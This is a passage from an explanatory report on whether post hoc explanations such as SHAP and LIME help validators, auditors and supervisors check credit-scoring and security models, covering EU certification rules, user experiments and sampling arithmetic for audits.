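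Al Rashid and colleagues report that the July changes left the correlation with breaches about the same. Companies may therefore receive different reasons under the new version even though it predicts breaches no better. Lenders face the same difficulty when choosing between equally accurate credit models.

### What the EU scheme certifies

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) set up the EUCC, the EU's main scheme for certifying the security of technology products. The scheme uses the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating product security. An applicant starts with a "security target", listing the security requirements it claims its product meets. The applicant can write its own target or follow a ready-made profile for a category such as payment terminals.

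A specialist laboratory then evaluates the product against the target, and a certification body reviews the laboratory's work. Applicants can't assess their own products. The evaluation must include independent functional tests and a search for exploitable weaknesses, and the applicant must supply the product's source code where necessary. The certificate's assurance level is "substantial" or "high", depending on how thoroughly the laboratory searched for weaknesses.

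A certificate normally lasts no more than five years, and products sold under it must be "strictly identical" to the one evaluated. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) amended the scheme to distinguish major changes, which may weaken the assurance in the certificate and need a new evaluation, from minor ones, which need only a maintenance procedure. It also requires ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to publish each security target so that buyers can see exactly what the applicant claimed.

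The EUCC's articles on evaluation and evidence do not provide for post hoc explanations. The supporting documents listed in the amendment cover smart cards, hardware security boxes and the accreditation of laboratories and certification bodies, and none of their titles refers to machine learning. An applicant might include a SHAP chart in its file as background, but the laboratory would still have to test the product.

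### Where machine learning enters

Rating firms, insurers, certification bodies and makers of security products could all use machine learning, and each would need a different kind of explanation. The examples below are invented.

| Use | Possible explanation | What an assessor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Rating a company | "Two infected machines lowered the rating most" | Whether the company owns the machines, and whether the rating rises without the finding |
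| Pricing cyber insurance | "An exposed remote-access port added $3,000 to the premium" | The price with the port closed, and past claims from companies with and without such ports |
| Sorting compliance evidence | The passage that the software matched to a requirement | Whether the passage supports the requirement, and what is in a sample of documents that the software set aside |
| Detecting attacks | "This app asks for permission to send text messages" | The verdict without that permission, and results on attacks that don't need it |

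Explanations are probably most useful for sorting evidence, because an assessor can read the highlighted passage and judge it herself. But she can't learn from that passage about a damaging test report that the software left out, so she also needs the sample.

Insurance prices are harder to check. Rerunning the pricing model shows whether the port added $3,000 to the price, but only claims can show whether that increase was justified. Breaches are relatively uncommon, so a single insurer may have few claims from companies with the same weakness.

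Researchers have concentrated on detecting attacks. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity* (D'Almeida e Mendes and Rios, 2023) reviews 36 studies published between 2018 and 2022, most of them about intrusions and malware. According to the review's summaries, none of the studies rated companies or certified products.

### Explaining attack detectors

An early comparison came from Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*. They tested six explanation methods on four neural networks. Two of the networks detected malicious Android apps, one detected malicious PDF files and one looked for vulnerabilities in source code. They measured accuracy by removing the top-ranked inputs, and stability by repeating each explanation. They also used four other criteria:

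- Sparsity: the explanation picks out few enough inputs for an analyst to examine.
- Completeness: the method never returns an empty or meaningless explanation.
- Efficiency: the analyst doesn't have to wait long.
- Robustness: an attacker can't separate the explanation from the model's real reasons.

Three of the methods, including LIME and SHAP, need only the model's outputs. When Warnecke and colleagues reran them on the same PDF file, on average fewer than half of the top ten inputs stayed the same. On one of the Android systems, which reads an app's instructions one by one, two runs of SHAP had on average less than one of their top 50 instructions in common. The other three methods use the network's internal numbers without random sampling, so they gave identical results on each run. Two of them, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, were also the most accurate overall.

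The methods that rely on outputs sometimes failed to produce a useful explanation. They need some of the altered copies to change the verdict, but removing features from a harmless app rarely makes it look malicious. For one Android system, Warnecke and colleagues estimate that more than 65% of apps would get a degenerate explanation for this reason. In one example, SHAP gave every feature a value of zero. This is a serious gap for someone assessing a detector, because the attacks the detector misses are among the apps it classes as harmless.

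These results are old and come from small networks. LIME and a third method, LEMNA, used 500 altered copies of each case, which is very few for an app with hundreds of thousands of instructions. More copies might have made their results more stable. The instability also doesn't apply to exact SHAP calculations for boosted trees, which involve no random draws.

The explanations did help Warnecke and colleagues find faults in the detectors. The PDF detector relied heavily on whether a file contained JavaScript, which appeared in 88% of the malicious files and about 6% of the harmless ones. An attacker might therefore escape detection by avoiding or disguising JavaScript. The detector also used the number of US letter-sized boxes, which has no obvious link to security. A laboratory could use such a finding to design a test, for instance by building malicious files without JavaScript and using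 the number that get through as evidence for or against the product.

The quality of the explanation an assessor can get depends on her access to the system. Warnecke and colleagues note that auditors of proprietary systems may have to use methods that need only outputs, and of these they recommend LIME. An auditor could also train a copy on the system's outputs and explain the copy. In their tests, explanations of the copy and the original shared about 70% of their top ten inputs for an Android system and 55% for the PDF detector. An EUCC laboratory can ask for source code and product details, so it is in a much better position to get a good explanation than a lender that buys a rating.

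### A readable score for open-source software

Another approach is to build the security score so that it needs no separate explanation. *Neuro-Bayesian-Symbolic Residual Attention Shallow Network* (Popescu-Bodorin and Togher, 2026) presents a network of 80 units in 12 layers, each unit with a named function, and uses it to score 20 well-known open-source projects. The final calculation is simple. The network takes a weighted average of a project's marks out of ten for its programming language, how exposed it is to attack, the size of its ecosystem, its record of vulnerabilities, and gaps in its security programme. It then adds an adjustment for six qualities that experts judge, such as how many other projects an attack would affect.

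For npm, which distributes JavaScript packages, the weighted average is

0.25 × 7 + 0.25 × 10 + 0.20 × 10 + 0.20 × 9 + 0.10 × 5 = 8.55

The experts' adjustment raises the score by 0.95 to a final 9.50, which counts as "critical". Anyone can repeat this calculation, as with a credit scorecard. The weights come from the researchers' analysis, not from training on data.

Popescu-Bodorin and Togher's worked example for npm does not use the standard values in their own table. They rate npm "critical" for the number of projects affected, "instant" for the speed at which an attack spreads, and "structural" for the nature of the weakness. The table gives these ratings values of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.40, which total 1.30, but the example adds 0.50, 0.25 and 0.20, which total 0.95. The published adjustment is lower than the table implies for 18 of the 20 projects. With the table's values, the encryption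 library OpenSSL would move from "high" to "critical", and the login software Keycloak from "medium" to "high".

Popescu-Bodorin and Togher describe the table's values as defaults that experts can adjust, so the differences may be deliberate. But one of their checks requires the adjustment to equal the sum of the table's values, apart from rounding. Either way, a reader who knows only that npm's reach is "critical" can't work out how much that rating added to the adjustment. Outsiders can find this discrepancy only because the researchers published every step, which is an advantage of their design.

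The validation supports much less than they claim. They report that real incidents confirmed 82% to 95% of the weaknesses predicted for a project, and that project rankings correlated with the frequency of known vulnerabilities at 0.72 to 0.84. But they chose only projects with at least one confirmed incident and a confidence score of at least 0.75. All 20 projects scored between 7.5 and 9.5. The test can't show whether the network would give a safe project a low score, because the sample was not designed to include safe projects.

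The correlation is also partly circular, since a project's record of vulnerabilities makes up 20% of the weighted average. The researchers tested no other model on the same projects, so they have no basis for saying that their network can outperform opaque ones. The study supports the more modest conclusion that experts can score well-known projects in a form that others can recompute. To test prediction, the researchers could score a random sample of projects and check a year later whether the scores predicted new vulnerabilities better than a count of old ones.

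### What a certificate says about a credit model

The EU's AI Act connects security certification with credit scoring. Article 15 requires high-risk systems, including those used for credit scoring, to have appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Suppliers must protect each system against outsiders who try to alter its behaviour, for example by tampering with the training data or crafting inputs that cause mistakes. The postponement to December 2027 also covers these duties.

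Under Article 42(2) of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system is presumed to meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it has a certificate from a scheme under the EU's Cybersecurity Act, such as the EUCC. The presumption applies only if the EU has published the scheme's references in its Official Journal, and only to requirements that the certificate covers. For example, a certificate for the hardware module that stores a bank's encryption keys would not cover the bank's scoring model.

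Even a certificate for the whole scoring system would be little evidence that the reasons it gives are correct. The presumption doesn't extend to Article 15's accuracy requirement, which in any case concerns the system's performance and not its explanations. The certified system would protect its reasons from tampering whether or not they were true. If a programming mistake made it report an applicant's long credit history as a reason for refusing her, when that history had counted in her favour, a laboratory looking for security weaknesses could still pass the product, because no attacker was involved and the mistake may give attackers no way in.

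Retraining that changes the main reasons for refusals would not by itself require a new evaluation under the EUCC, because only changes that may weaken the security assurance count as major.

A supplier could claim in its security target that nobody can alter an explanation before it reaches the applicant. A laboratory could test that claim by trying to alter one. The lender would have to check separately that the explanation was correct when the system produced it.

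## Do explanations help auditors and reviewers find errors?

Explanations can help a validator find some faults in a model, such as an input it should not use. There is much less evidence that they help people judge individual cases. In experiments with fraud analysts and consumers, explanations often made people more confident without making them more accurate. Most of these experiments tested people reviewing single decisions, so the results are weaker evidence about validators, who examine a whole model.

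### What a validator does with an explanation

A validator can start with a global chart, which shows the average size of each input's attribution across many applicants. She compares it with what she knows about lending. She would expect missed payments and card use near the top, so if the hour at which people applied comes third, she needs to find out why. It helps to write down the expected order before looking at the chart, because it is easy to invent a plausible story for almost any input afterwards. (People who apply at three in the morning may be desperate for money, or they may work nights.)

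She also looks for inputs that the lender cannot lawfully use or that would not have existed when it made its decision. The model's input list shows which fields it receives, and the chart gives her a rough idea of how much each one matters.

The auditor then reads the reasons given for a sample of individual refusals. If a long credit history counted against an applicant, she can enter a shorter one, rerun the model and ask the developers about the result.

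Once the model is in use, the validator can track the average attributions from month to month. Suppose income normally adds nothing to the average applicant's log-odds of default, but in May it adds 0.6. She discovers that a data supplier has started sending monthly incomes in a field that used to hold annual ones. The problem might have taken a year to show up in repayment records. A simple check on average income would also have caught the error, but the attributions show how much it affects scores. A change in attributions can also be harmless, for example if the lender has started to attract younger applicants.

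### A leaked input that stands out

A leaked input contains information that the lender gets only after the outcome is known, or nearly known. Suppose a lender trains a model on 10,000 past loans, of which 1,000 defaulted. By mistake, the data include a field for whether the collections department ever phoned the borrower. The department phoned 900 of the defaulters and 90 of the 9,000 borrowers who repaid.

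A model that relied almost entirely on this field would assign a PD of 91% to borrowers who got a call and 1.1% to everyone else. Its AUC on past loans would be about 0.945, well above most credit models. The average PD is 10%, so a call adds 81 percentage points and the absence of one subtracts 9. The average size of the field's attribution across all borrowers is 16 points. If no other input averages more than 2 points, this field's bar will be by far the longest on the chart, and a validator who reads its label will probably see the problem at once.

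The model would be useless for new applicants. The collections department has not phoned any of them, so nearly all would get a PD of about 1.1% and pass a cut-off of 8%, although one in ten would default.

The suspiciously high AUC was already a sign of a problem, but the chart showed the validator which field was responsible, so she did not have to check every input in turn. She still had to know when the lender fills in that field, which the chart does not show. If the field had been labelled "contact code 7", she might have taken it for a legitimate predictor.

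### A stand-in that stays hidden

Suppose a model includes 20 yes-or-no inputs about shopping and phone use, such as whether the applicant has a prepaid phone. Each "yes" adds 0.25 to the log-odds of default. The applicants come from two ethnic groups of equal size, A and B. For each input, the answer is "yes" for 60% of group A and 40% of group B.

On the global chart, each of these inputs has an average attribution of only 0.125. If missed payments average 0.6 and card use 0.5, a validator could reasonably ignore all 20 small bars. But the average member of group A has 12 "yes" answers, compared with 8 in group B. This makes group A's log-odds 1.0 higher, enough to raise a PD from 8% to 19%.

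Someone who guessed an applicant's group from any one of the 20 inputs would be right 60% of the time, but using all 20 would raise that to about 81%, provided that the inputs are related to each other only through the applicant's group.

Combining the 20 inputs into one bar would help, because its average attribution would be about 0.6, as large as that of missed payments. The validator would then know that shopping and phone use matter a lot, but not that they are correlated with ethnicity. To discover that, she has to know or estimate each applicant's ethnicity and compare scores across groups. She also needs repayment records to judge whether the difference in PDs matches a difference in defaults.

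### Early experiments with fraud analysts

Some of the most realistic experiments involve fraud analysts, who decide whether to approve payments that a model has flagged. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), Jesus, Bento and colleagues, most of them from the fraud-detection company Feedzai, tested three professional analysts on online purchases that were hard for a model to classify, half of which were fraudulent. The analysts worked first with the transaction data alone, then with the model's score added, and finally with an explanation too. The explanations came from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, another attribution method for tree models.

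The analysts' accuracy was 62% with the data alone but only 51% with the score, which is close to chance. With explanations added to the score, it was between 57% and 60%, but this gain over the score alone was not statistically significant. The researchers had chosen their sample of 300 purchases per method to detect a difference of 15 points, so they could easily have missed a smaller one. The analysts also saw the explanations last, so practice may account for some of the improvement. Decisions averaged 60 seconds with the data, 45 with the score and 43 to 50 with explanations.

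Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same three analysts in a more realistic setting in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022). About 15% of the purchases were fraudulent, as in the merchant's real data, and the analysts could refer a case to a senior colleague. Each condition had 500 purchases. The researchers also added two placebo explanations, one with inputs picked at random and one with irrelevant facts such as the last two digits of the customer's internet address.

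The main measure of the analysts' performance was the share of possible revenue that the merchant lost through their wrong decisions. Accuracy is a poor measure here, because someone who approved every purchase would be right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition. The revenue measure counts a missed fraud as a loss of three times the purchase price and a wrongly blocked sale as a loss of 0.8 times the price.

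| Information shown | Revenue lost | Fraud caught | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data only | 9.5% | 48.6% | 79 seconds |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 49.3% | 51 seconds |
| Data, score and SHAP | 9.7% | 38.4% | 67 seconds |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 40.5% | 66 seconds |
| Data, score and LIME | 11.6% | 38.7% | 58 seconds |
| Data, score and random inputs | 9.0% | 38.7% | 56 seconds |
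| Data, score and irrelevant facts | 9.7% | 29.9% | 62 seconds |

The score saved analysts 28 seconds, but explanations slowed them down again. The times include an assumed ten minutes for each case that an analyst referred to a senior colleague. On that assumption, about 22 of the 28 seconds came from fewer referrals.

None of the three real explanation methods significantly changed the revenue lost or the share of fraud caught, compared with the score alone. The lower detection rates with explanations could be due to chance, since each condition contained only about 75 frauds, but they don't support the idea that explanations help analysts notice fraud they would otherwise miss.

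The real explanations did make the analysts more confident. They said they were sure of their decision in 24% of cases with the score alone, 27% with SHAP (not a significant increase), 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. With the placebo explanations, their confidence fell back to roughly the level for the score alone, so they could tell that something was wrong with those explanations. But their decisions were about as good as with the real ones, which suggests that they made little use of either.

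Amarasinghe and colleagues think the model and the analysts may have been picking up the same signals, in which case the analysts would have learned little from an explanation. The analysts said in interviews that explanations helped them find parts of a record to look at, but that they also needed other information. Both experiments relied on the same three analysts, so others might respond differently.

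### A larger test in 2026

In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) tested 37 people, some of them professional fraud analysts, in 3,735 case reviews. The cases came from a private fraud dataset and four public ones, two of which concerned credit. Participants saw a model's score, either alone or with an explanation based on one of eight versions of Shapley values, and decided whether the case was risky. The versions differed in what they substituted for an absent input. Each participant worked under several conditions in random order, which largely keeps practice from biasing the comparison between them.

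None of the eight versions significantly changed accuracy. The odds of a correct decision ranged from 0.76 to 1.19 times the odds without an explanation, but these estimates are imprecise. If people were right 80% of the time without an explanation, the result for one typical version would be compatible with accuracy of about 73% to 85% with an explanation. Explanations could therefore still improve accuracy by a useful amount, though not dramatically.

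The effects on confidence were clearer. Three versions raised the odds of reporting a higher level of confidence by 49% to 58%. If half the participants would otherwise have reported strong confidence, a 58% increase in the odds would raise that share to about 61%. The largest increase came from the observational version, which can assign importance to an input that the model does not use.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues describe higher confidence with unchanged accuracy as a serious risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output too readily. Their result is consistent with that bias but does not establish it, because people can feel more confident in a decision they would have made anyway. A more direct test would compare how often people accepted wrong scores with and without an explanation.

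The further the model's score was from the truth, the less likely participants were to be right, and the effect was large. Some cases may have been hard for both people and the model, but participants were not reliably correcting the model's errors.

The study also found that technical tests of explanations did not predict which ones people would find clear. The version that used zero for absent inputs did best on a test that removed the top-ranked inputs, but participants rated it the least clear of the eight. An operator that chooses a method for its fidelity still has to check whether reviewers can use it.

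### Consumers judging credit decisions

The FCA tested credit decisions directly. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) showed 8,860 UK adults five loan decisions by a simple algorithm and asked them to accept or challenge each one. Participants earned money for correct answers. Consumers are not auditors, but three of the decisions contained the kinds of error that a validator looks for:

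- The algorithm's data wrongly included a debt collection account.
- The algorithm refused someone because of debt collection accounts alone, despite an income of £180,000 and low card use.
- The algorithm refused someone without considering an income of £280,000.

The researchers randomly gave each participant one of four explanations. The control group saw all the data available to the algorithm, with their sources and the averages for past applicants. A second group saw only the inputs the algorithm had considered, with the importance and direction of each. A third group saw both explanations, and a fourth saw both along with the exact decision rule.

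| Share of participants who... | All available data | Important inputs | Combination | Combination and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged correctly, average of five decisions | 82% | 79% | 78% | 75% |
| Challenged the wrong data | 92% | 94% | 94% | 92% |
| Challenged the reliance on one input | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Challenged the failure to consider income | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |
| Felt confident about challenging decisions | 72% | 78% | 76% | 76% |

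Information about how the algorithm worked made people slightly better at spotting a false record and much worse at spotting bad reasoning. It also made them more confident. All four groups accepted the two correct decisions about 94% of the time or more, so the control group did not do better at spotting bad reasoning simply by objecting more often.

The three groups that learned which inputs mattered were 16 to 18 percentage points more likely to identify the algorithm's most important input. Belton and colleagues suggest that the extra detail made errors harder to see, or that it led people to check whether the algorithm had followed its rule instead of whether the rule made sense. The second suggestion fits the finding that giving people the exact rule reduced correct challenges to the algorithm's reliance on one input by about 12 points compared with giving them the combination alone.

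A validator could make the same mistake. If the explanation for a refusal is debt collection accounts and the applicant has one, she may mark the case as correct without asking whether the model should also have weighed income.

The experiment can't show whether explanations are better than none, because every group received some kind of explanation. The researchers also used their own predictions of missed payments to decide which refusals were wrong. Participants could check the false record against the applicant's profile, but for the other two errors they had to rely on their own sense of who is a good borrower, and someone who believes that rich people always repay would have done well on both.

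### The average across many experiments

Explanations might help in other settings even if they did little in these. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 27 articles in which people chose between fixed options, such as approve or decline. It measured effects in standard deviations so that results from different tasks could be compared.

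People who had both an AI system's prediction and an explanation did 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help, which means the average person with both did better than about 70% of the unaided group. But most of that gain came from the prediction. People with both did only 0.09 standard deviations better than people who had the prediction alone, which means the average person with both did better than about 54% of the prediction-only group.

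Even that small gain may be an overestimate. The estimated effect was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, but 0.05 and not significant in those with a low risk. When Haag left out the high-risk studies, the overall estimate fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant. Feature attributions had an estimated effect of 0.11 and counterfactuals −0.02, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

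An average close to zero can hide tasks where explanations help and others where they do harm. Haag cites an experiment by Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, in *Explainable AI and Information Processing*, as an example of harm. Participants played a lending-like game in which an investor can keep her money or risk it on a borrower who may choose not to repay. According to Haag, the explanations changed how people weighed information, and their decisions got worse. Similarly, a loan officer who learns from a chart that card use matters might give it too much weight in cases where the model is wrong about it.

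Haag's analysis covers only accuracy, so it cannot show whether explanations save time or improve people's understanding of a model over several months.

### Financial auditors and data scientists

Financial auditors check a company's accounts, including estimates that depend on models, such as a bank's expected loan losses. They often rely on specialists to evaluate these estimates, and US inspectors have repeatedly found problems with how auditors use specialists. Commerford and Holman (2022), in *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, studied how auditors respond when the specialist is a person or a computer system. When the specialist's explanation was less specific, auditors thought about the evidence less thoroughly, and their judgments showed signs of algorithm aversion, a tendency to discount a computer's advice because it comes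 from a computer.

This suggests that a vague explanation can lead auditors to dismiss sound evidence, whereas the other experiments mostly raise the opposite concern. An auditor may give less weight to a good model if the bank says "the model considers economic conditions" than if it specifies how a two-point rise in unemployment changes expected losses. But the study examined how much auditors relied on evidence, not whether specific explanations helped them find mistakes. A specific explanation could make a bad estimate more persuasive.

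Technical training does not remove the risk of misplaced trust. Krishna and colleagues found that even data scientists seldom have a sound way to choose between conflicting explanations. Lakkaraju and Bastani, cited by Amarasinghe and colleagues, found that explanations can mislead users into trusting biased models. A developer seeking approval for a model could therefore choose the chart most likely to reassure the validator, perhaps without realising it.

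### A debugging aid or false reassurance

The best argument for explanations is that they show a validator where to look. She can't investigate hundreds of inputs, so a chart that ranks a collections field first saves her a great deal of time. If the chart is misleading, she loses an afternoon on a harmless input. She can usually check whether the field matters by changing its value and rerunning the model, or by retraining the model without it. Researchers have found real weaknesses this way, such as the malware detector's reliance on JavaScript.

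A fraud analyst with a minute per case has no time for such follow-up. She can only accept the explanation, ignore it or check it against the record, and the experiments suggest that this rarely improves her decision. Analysts' poor results are therefore only weak evidence against using explanations for debugging.

Explanations may do harm when nothing in them looks odd. A busy validator who sees a chart with missed payments at the top and 20 tiny bars at the bottom may decide that the model is sensible and stop there. The chart makes her review worse if she would otherwise have compared the scores of different groups. This danger is realistic because explanations raised people's confidence in several experiments, but none of them measured whether validators skip other tests after seeing a reassuring chart.

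Validators can reduce the danger by investigating any odd attribution chart and continuing their checks even when the charts look normal. They can also run the group comparisons and tests on later loans before looking at any attributions, so the charts can't influence which tests they choose.

None of these experiments gave professional validators a credit model with a hidden fault and compared how often they found it with and without explanations. The FCA's experiment comes closest, but its participants were consumers, who saw five decisions and could not rerun the algorithm. The case for using explanations to debug models therefore depends mostly on individual examples, and people are more likely to publish the faults that a chart revealed than the ones it missed.

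### Project Noor

Bank supervisors usually see the explanations that a bank chooses to show them. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) is trying to give supervisors their own tools through *Project Noor* (2025). Its Innovation Hub runs the project from Hong Kong with the Hong Kong Monetary Authority and the FCA, and BIS has also named the Saudi Central Bank as a partner. BIS announced the project on 18 August 2025, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Innovation Hub launches Project Noor to explain AI models* (2025).

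The partners in Noor plan to build a prototype that supervisors can use to check how transparent a bank's model is, whether it treats similar customers consistently and how well it performs when its inputs change. The prototype would present the model's logic in plain language and charts while protecting customers' privacy. Banks would remain responsible for explaining their models, and BIS does not intend Noor to set binding standards.

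Central Banking's *Supervisors to work with tech sector on AI transparency project* reports that the partners in Project Noor planned to work with AI firms and the banking industry over 12 months. More than a year after the launch, the BIS project page still lists Noor as ongoing and gives no results.

Independent tools would let a supervisor choose her own reference group and explanation method instead of accepting the bank's. Noor's planned checks on consistency and robustness may be more valuable than its explanations, because the checks test the model's behaviour directly. To run them, though, supervisors need access to the model, or must at least be able to send it test cases.

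Central Banking notes that supervisors must also know enough about the technology to challenge firms' models effectively. Many authorities are far from ready to do this. In the Cambridge survey, only 24% of authorities collected data on how the industry uses AI, and 43% had no plans to start within two years, according to Global News' *Regulators lag banks in AI as Anthropic's Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026).

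Noor's partners could test whether the prototype helps by giving supervisors a set of credit models, some sound and some with planted faults such as a leaked field or a stand-in for ethnicity. Half the supervisors would use the prototype and half their normal methods. The partners could then compare how many faults each group found, how many sound models they wrongly rejected and how sure they were of their answers.

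## Why does an explanation not prove that a model behaves as its operator claims?

An explanation describes what a model did with one application, or what it does on average with many, but most operators claim more than that. A lender could send accurate reasons to everyone it refuses while running a model that uses a proxy for ethnicity, understates risk or differs from the version its validators approved. The operator also usually chooses the explanation method, the reference point and which cases an auditor sees.

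### What accurate reasons leave open

The operator's narrowest claim is that particular inputs drove a particular decision. For the invented applicant with a PD of 22%, the Shapley shares support this claim directly. But they are only one of several accurate accounts, since comparing her with a different approved applicant removed card use from the list. Counterfactuals vary even more. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) reports more than 100 for each person in the German credit data, using a common type of complex model. An applicant who receives one can't tell why the lender picked it.

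The reasons a lender gives one applicant are little evidence of how it treats others, since boosted trees can weigh the same missed payment very differently in another applicant's file. *Explaining Explainability* (Bauer, Gill and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that counterfactuals on their own do not reveal a pattern of misbehaviour across many cases.

The claim that a model uses no stand-ins for forbidden inputs needs a different kind of evidence, and US lenders already check it separately. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists about how lenders test for discrimination. Lenders usually start by asking whether each input has an intuitive link to creditworthiness and how closely it correlates with a protected trait, and some sort inputs into green, yellow and red lists. Lenders then separately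 review the riskiest models, such as those that approve or price loans, for their effects on different groups.

The second review matters because harmless-looking inputs can act together. Each of the 20 invented inputs about shopping and phone use correlated with ethnicity at only 0.2, so a reviewer who checked them one at a time might well pass them all. An accurate explanation that listed "prepaid phone" as a minor factor would give her no reason to reconsider.

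Explanations are even weaker evidence that a model performs as documented. Suppose a lender's model gives every borrower half the PD it should, so that 44% of the borrowers it rates at 22% go on to default. The Shapley shares would still add up to the gap between 22% and the reference applicant's 5%, and they would accurately describe a badly wrong model. Bordt and colleagues trained a classifier to 96% accuracy on breast cancer cases, then trained the same kind of classifier on random labels, from which it could learn nothing useful. The SHAP explanations of the two classifiers were hard to tell apart.

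An explanation also doesn't identify the version of the model that produced it unless the operator adds that information. Two models can make mostly the same decisions for different reasons. In another of Bordt and colleagues' tests, a linear model and a random forest made the same diabetes prediction in 94% of cases, but their SHAP explanations could differ considerably even where the predictions matched. On the German credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for boosted trees also worked for logistic regression. Two versions of one lender's model would usually be more alike than these pairs.

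### How many explanations an auditor would have to read

Suppose a fault affects 1% of a lender's decisions, and an auditor reads the explanations for 100 decisions chosen at random. The chance that she sees no affected decision is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If a fault affects a share p of decisions, the number n that she needs for a 95% chance of including at least one is

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

At a fault rate p of 1%, the number of explanations needed, n, is 299. For rare faults, n is roughly 3/p, so a fault that affects one decision in a thousand requires about 3,000 explanations.

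By the same arithmetic, if the auditor finds nothing wrong in 100 random cases, she can be 95% confident only that the fault affects less than about 3% of decisions. At a lender that makes 50,000 decisions a year, the fault could still affect nearly 1,500 people.

These figures hold only if the explanation would reveal the fault and the auditor would recognise it. In the FCA's experiment, only 40% of the consumers who saw the important inputs challenged a refusal that did not take a very large income into account. A trained auditor would probably do better, but if she also caught only 40% of affected cases, she would need 748 explanations instead of 299. If no single explanation can show the fault, as when 20 weak inputs together stand in for ethnicity, she will not find it by reading explanations one by one, however many she reads.

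An auditor who knows which group to check needs far fewer explanations. Suppose all the affected decisions concern self-employed people, who make up 5% of applicants. The fault then affects one in five of them, and 14 randomly chosen explanations from that group have a 95% chance of including an affected case. But she has to suspect the group first, and she may have no reason to if the explanations she has seen look ordinary.

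The calculation doesn't apply if the operator selects the cases. A lender might innocently hand over the files that were easiest to retrieve, which could all come from one branch or one month. An auditor can't claim 95% confidence from such a sample, however large it is.

Testing a sample of cases can also miss differences between versions of a model. If two versions decide differently for 1% of applicants, they will agree on all of 100 random test cases 37% of the time.

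### When the explainer and the reader want different things

Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings, where everyone wants the most informative explanation, from adversarial ones, where interests conflict. A developer debugging her own model is in a cooperative setting. A refused applicant may want to contest the decision, while the bank wants it to stand, so the bank has little incentive to give an explanation that helps the applicant.

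They argue that an explanation serves its legal purposes, such as letting people contest a decision or do better next time, only if it is true. But a complex model has no single true reason for a decision, because each explanation method summarises the model's behaviour differently. The lender chooses the method, its settings, the reference data and the model itself, so it can favour an explanation that suits it without saying anything false. Outsiders have no agreed standard for rejecting that choice. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also warn that misleading explanations can appear plausible.

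Bordt and colleagues add that explanations are of little use even when an examiner has access to the model. Even to check that an explanation has anything to do with the model, she has to be able to run the model on cases. If she can do that, she doesn't need the explanation, because she can test directly for discrimination using data she has chosen herself.

The argument is persuasive when a lender can choose how to produce its explanations, but weaker when someone else has fixed those choices. If a regulator specified the reference group, the grouping of inputs and the version of SHAP, there would be a correct answer to compare with the lender's, even though another specification would give different reasons. Interests also conflict less on some questions than on others. A bank loses money when its model underestimates defaults, so it usually wants accurate PDs as much as its supervisor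 does, though it may be willing to take more risk.

Explanations can still make an audit easier. *XAudit* (2022) considers an auditor who can't see a confidential model but can submit cases and receive a decision and an explanation for each. She wants to know whether the model is sensitive to a particular input, such as postcode. For a linear model, the nearest approved application, measured in a straight line, differs from the applicant's in every input the model uses and in no others, so one truthful counterfactual would show whether the model uses postcode. *XAudit* also tested "anchors", explanations that give a range of inputs within which the decision stays the same. Typical anchors greatly reduced the number of cases the auditor had to submit, but the worst ones did not. Explanations save this work only if the auditor can rely on them, which is the point in dispute.

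Checking a model's explanations without access to the model can be extremely difficult. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) asked what applicants or an outside auditor could learn by pooling decisions and explanations. In their set-up, an explanation consists of a neighbourhood around the applicant and a simple rule that should match the model's decisions inside it, much as in LIME. To test the rule, the auditor needs other applicants in the same neighbourhood.

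Checking a local explanation requires other applicants in the neighbourhood it covers, and in credit data with many inputs there may be none. If a neighbourhood covers half of all applicants on each of 30 unrelated inputs, only about one applicant in a billion would fall inside it on all 30. Real inputs overlap, so the true share would be larger, but Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the amount of data needed grows as neighbourhoods shrink. They also prove that checking is feasible when neighbourhoods are reasonably large, as they might be for a model with few inputs, so their conclusion that groups of users are never in a position to audit such explanations seems too strong. Their result doesn't cover SHAP, which does not define a neighbourhood.

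An auditor who can submit made-up applications largely avoids this problem because she can create as many as she likes that closely resemble the applicant's. Even then, a rule that matches the model's decisions could mislead in some other way, so Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg treat passing the test as necessary but not sufficient for trust.

### What a regulator should ask a lender to disclose

Bordt and colleagues say that a society unwilling to give operators any discretion should ban black boxes in favour of interpretable or otherwise constrained models. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) uses economic theory to ask when such a ban does more good than harm. In its model, a regulator and a lender want somewhat different things from a credit score, and the regulator can understand only a short description of the score, such as the average effects of five inputs.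 The regulator first decides what values the description may show. The lender then chooses the model it prefers among those whose descriptions comply.

The regulator controls only what the lender's description of its model covers, and the lender controls the rest. In one example, a model uses two inputs, past default and whether the applicant has a credit line secured on her home. The credit line is a good sign in normal times but a bad one in a downturn. The lender cares about the average effect, while the regulator cares about the downturn. If the lender has to describe only how its model treats past default, it can describe that accurately and still treat the credit line as a good sign.

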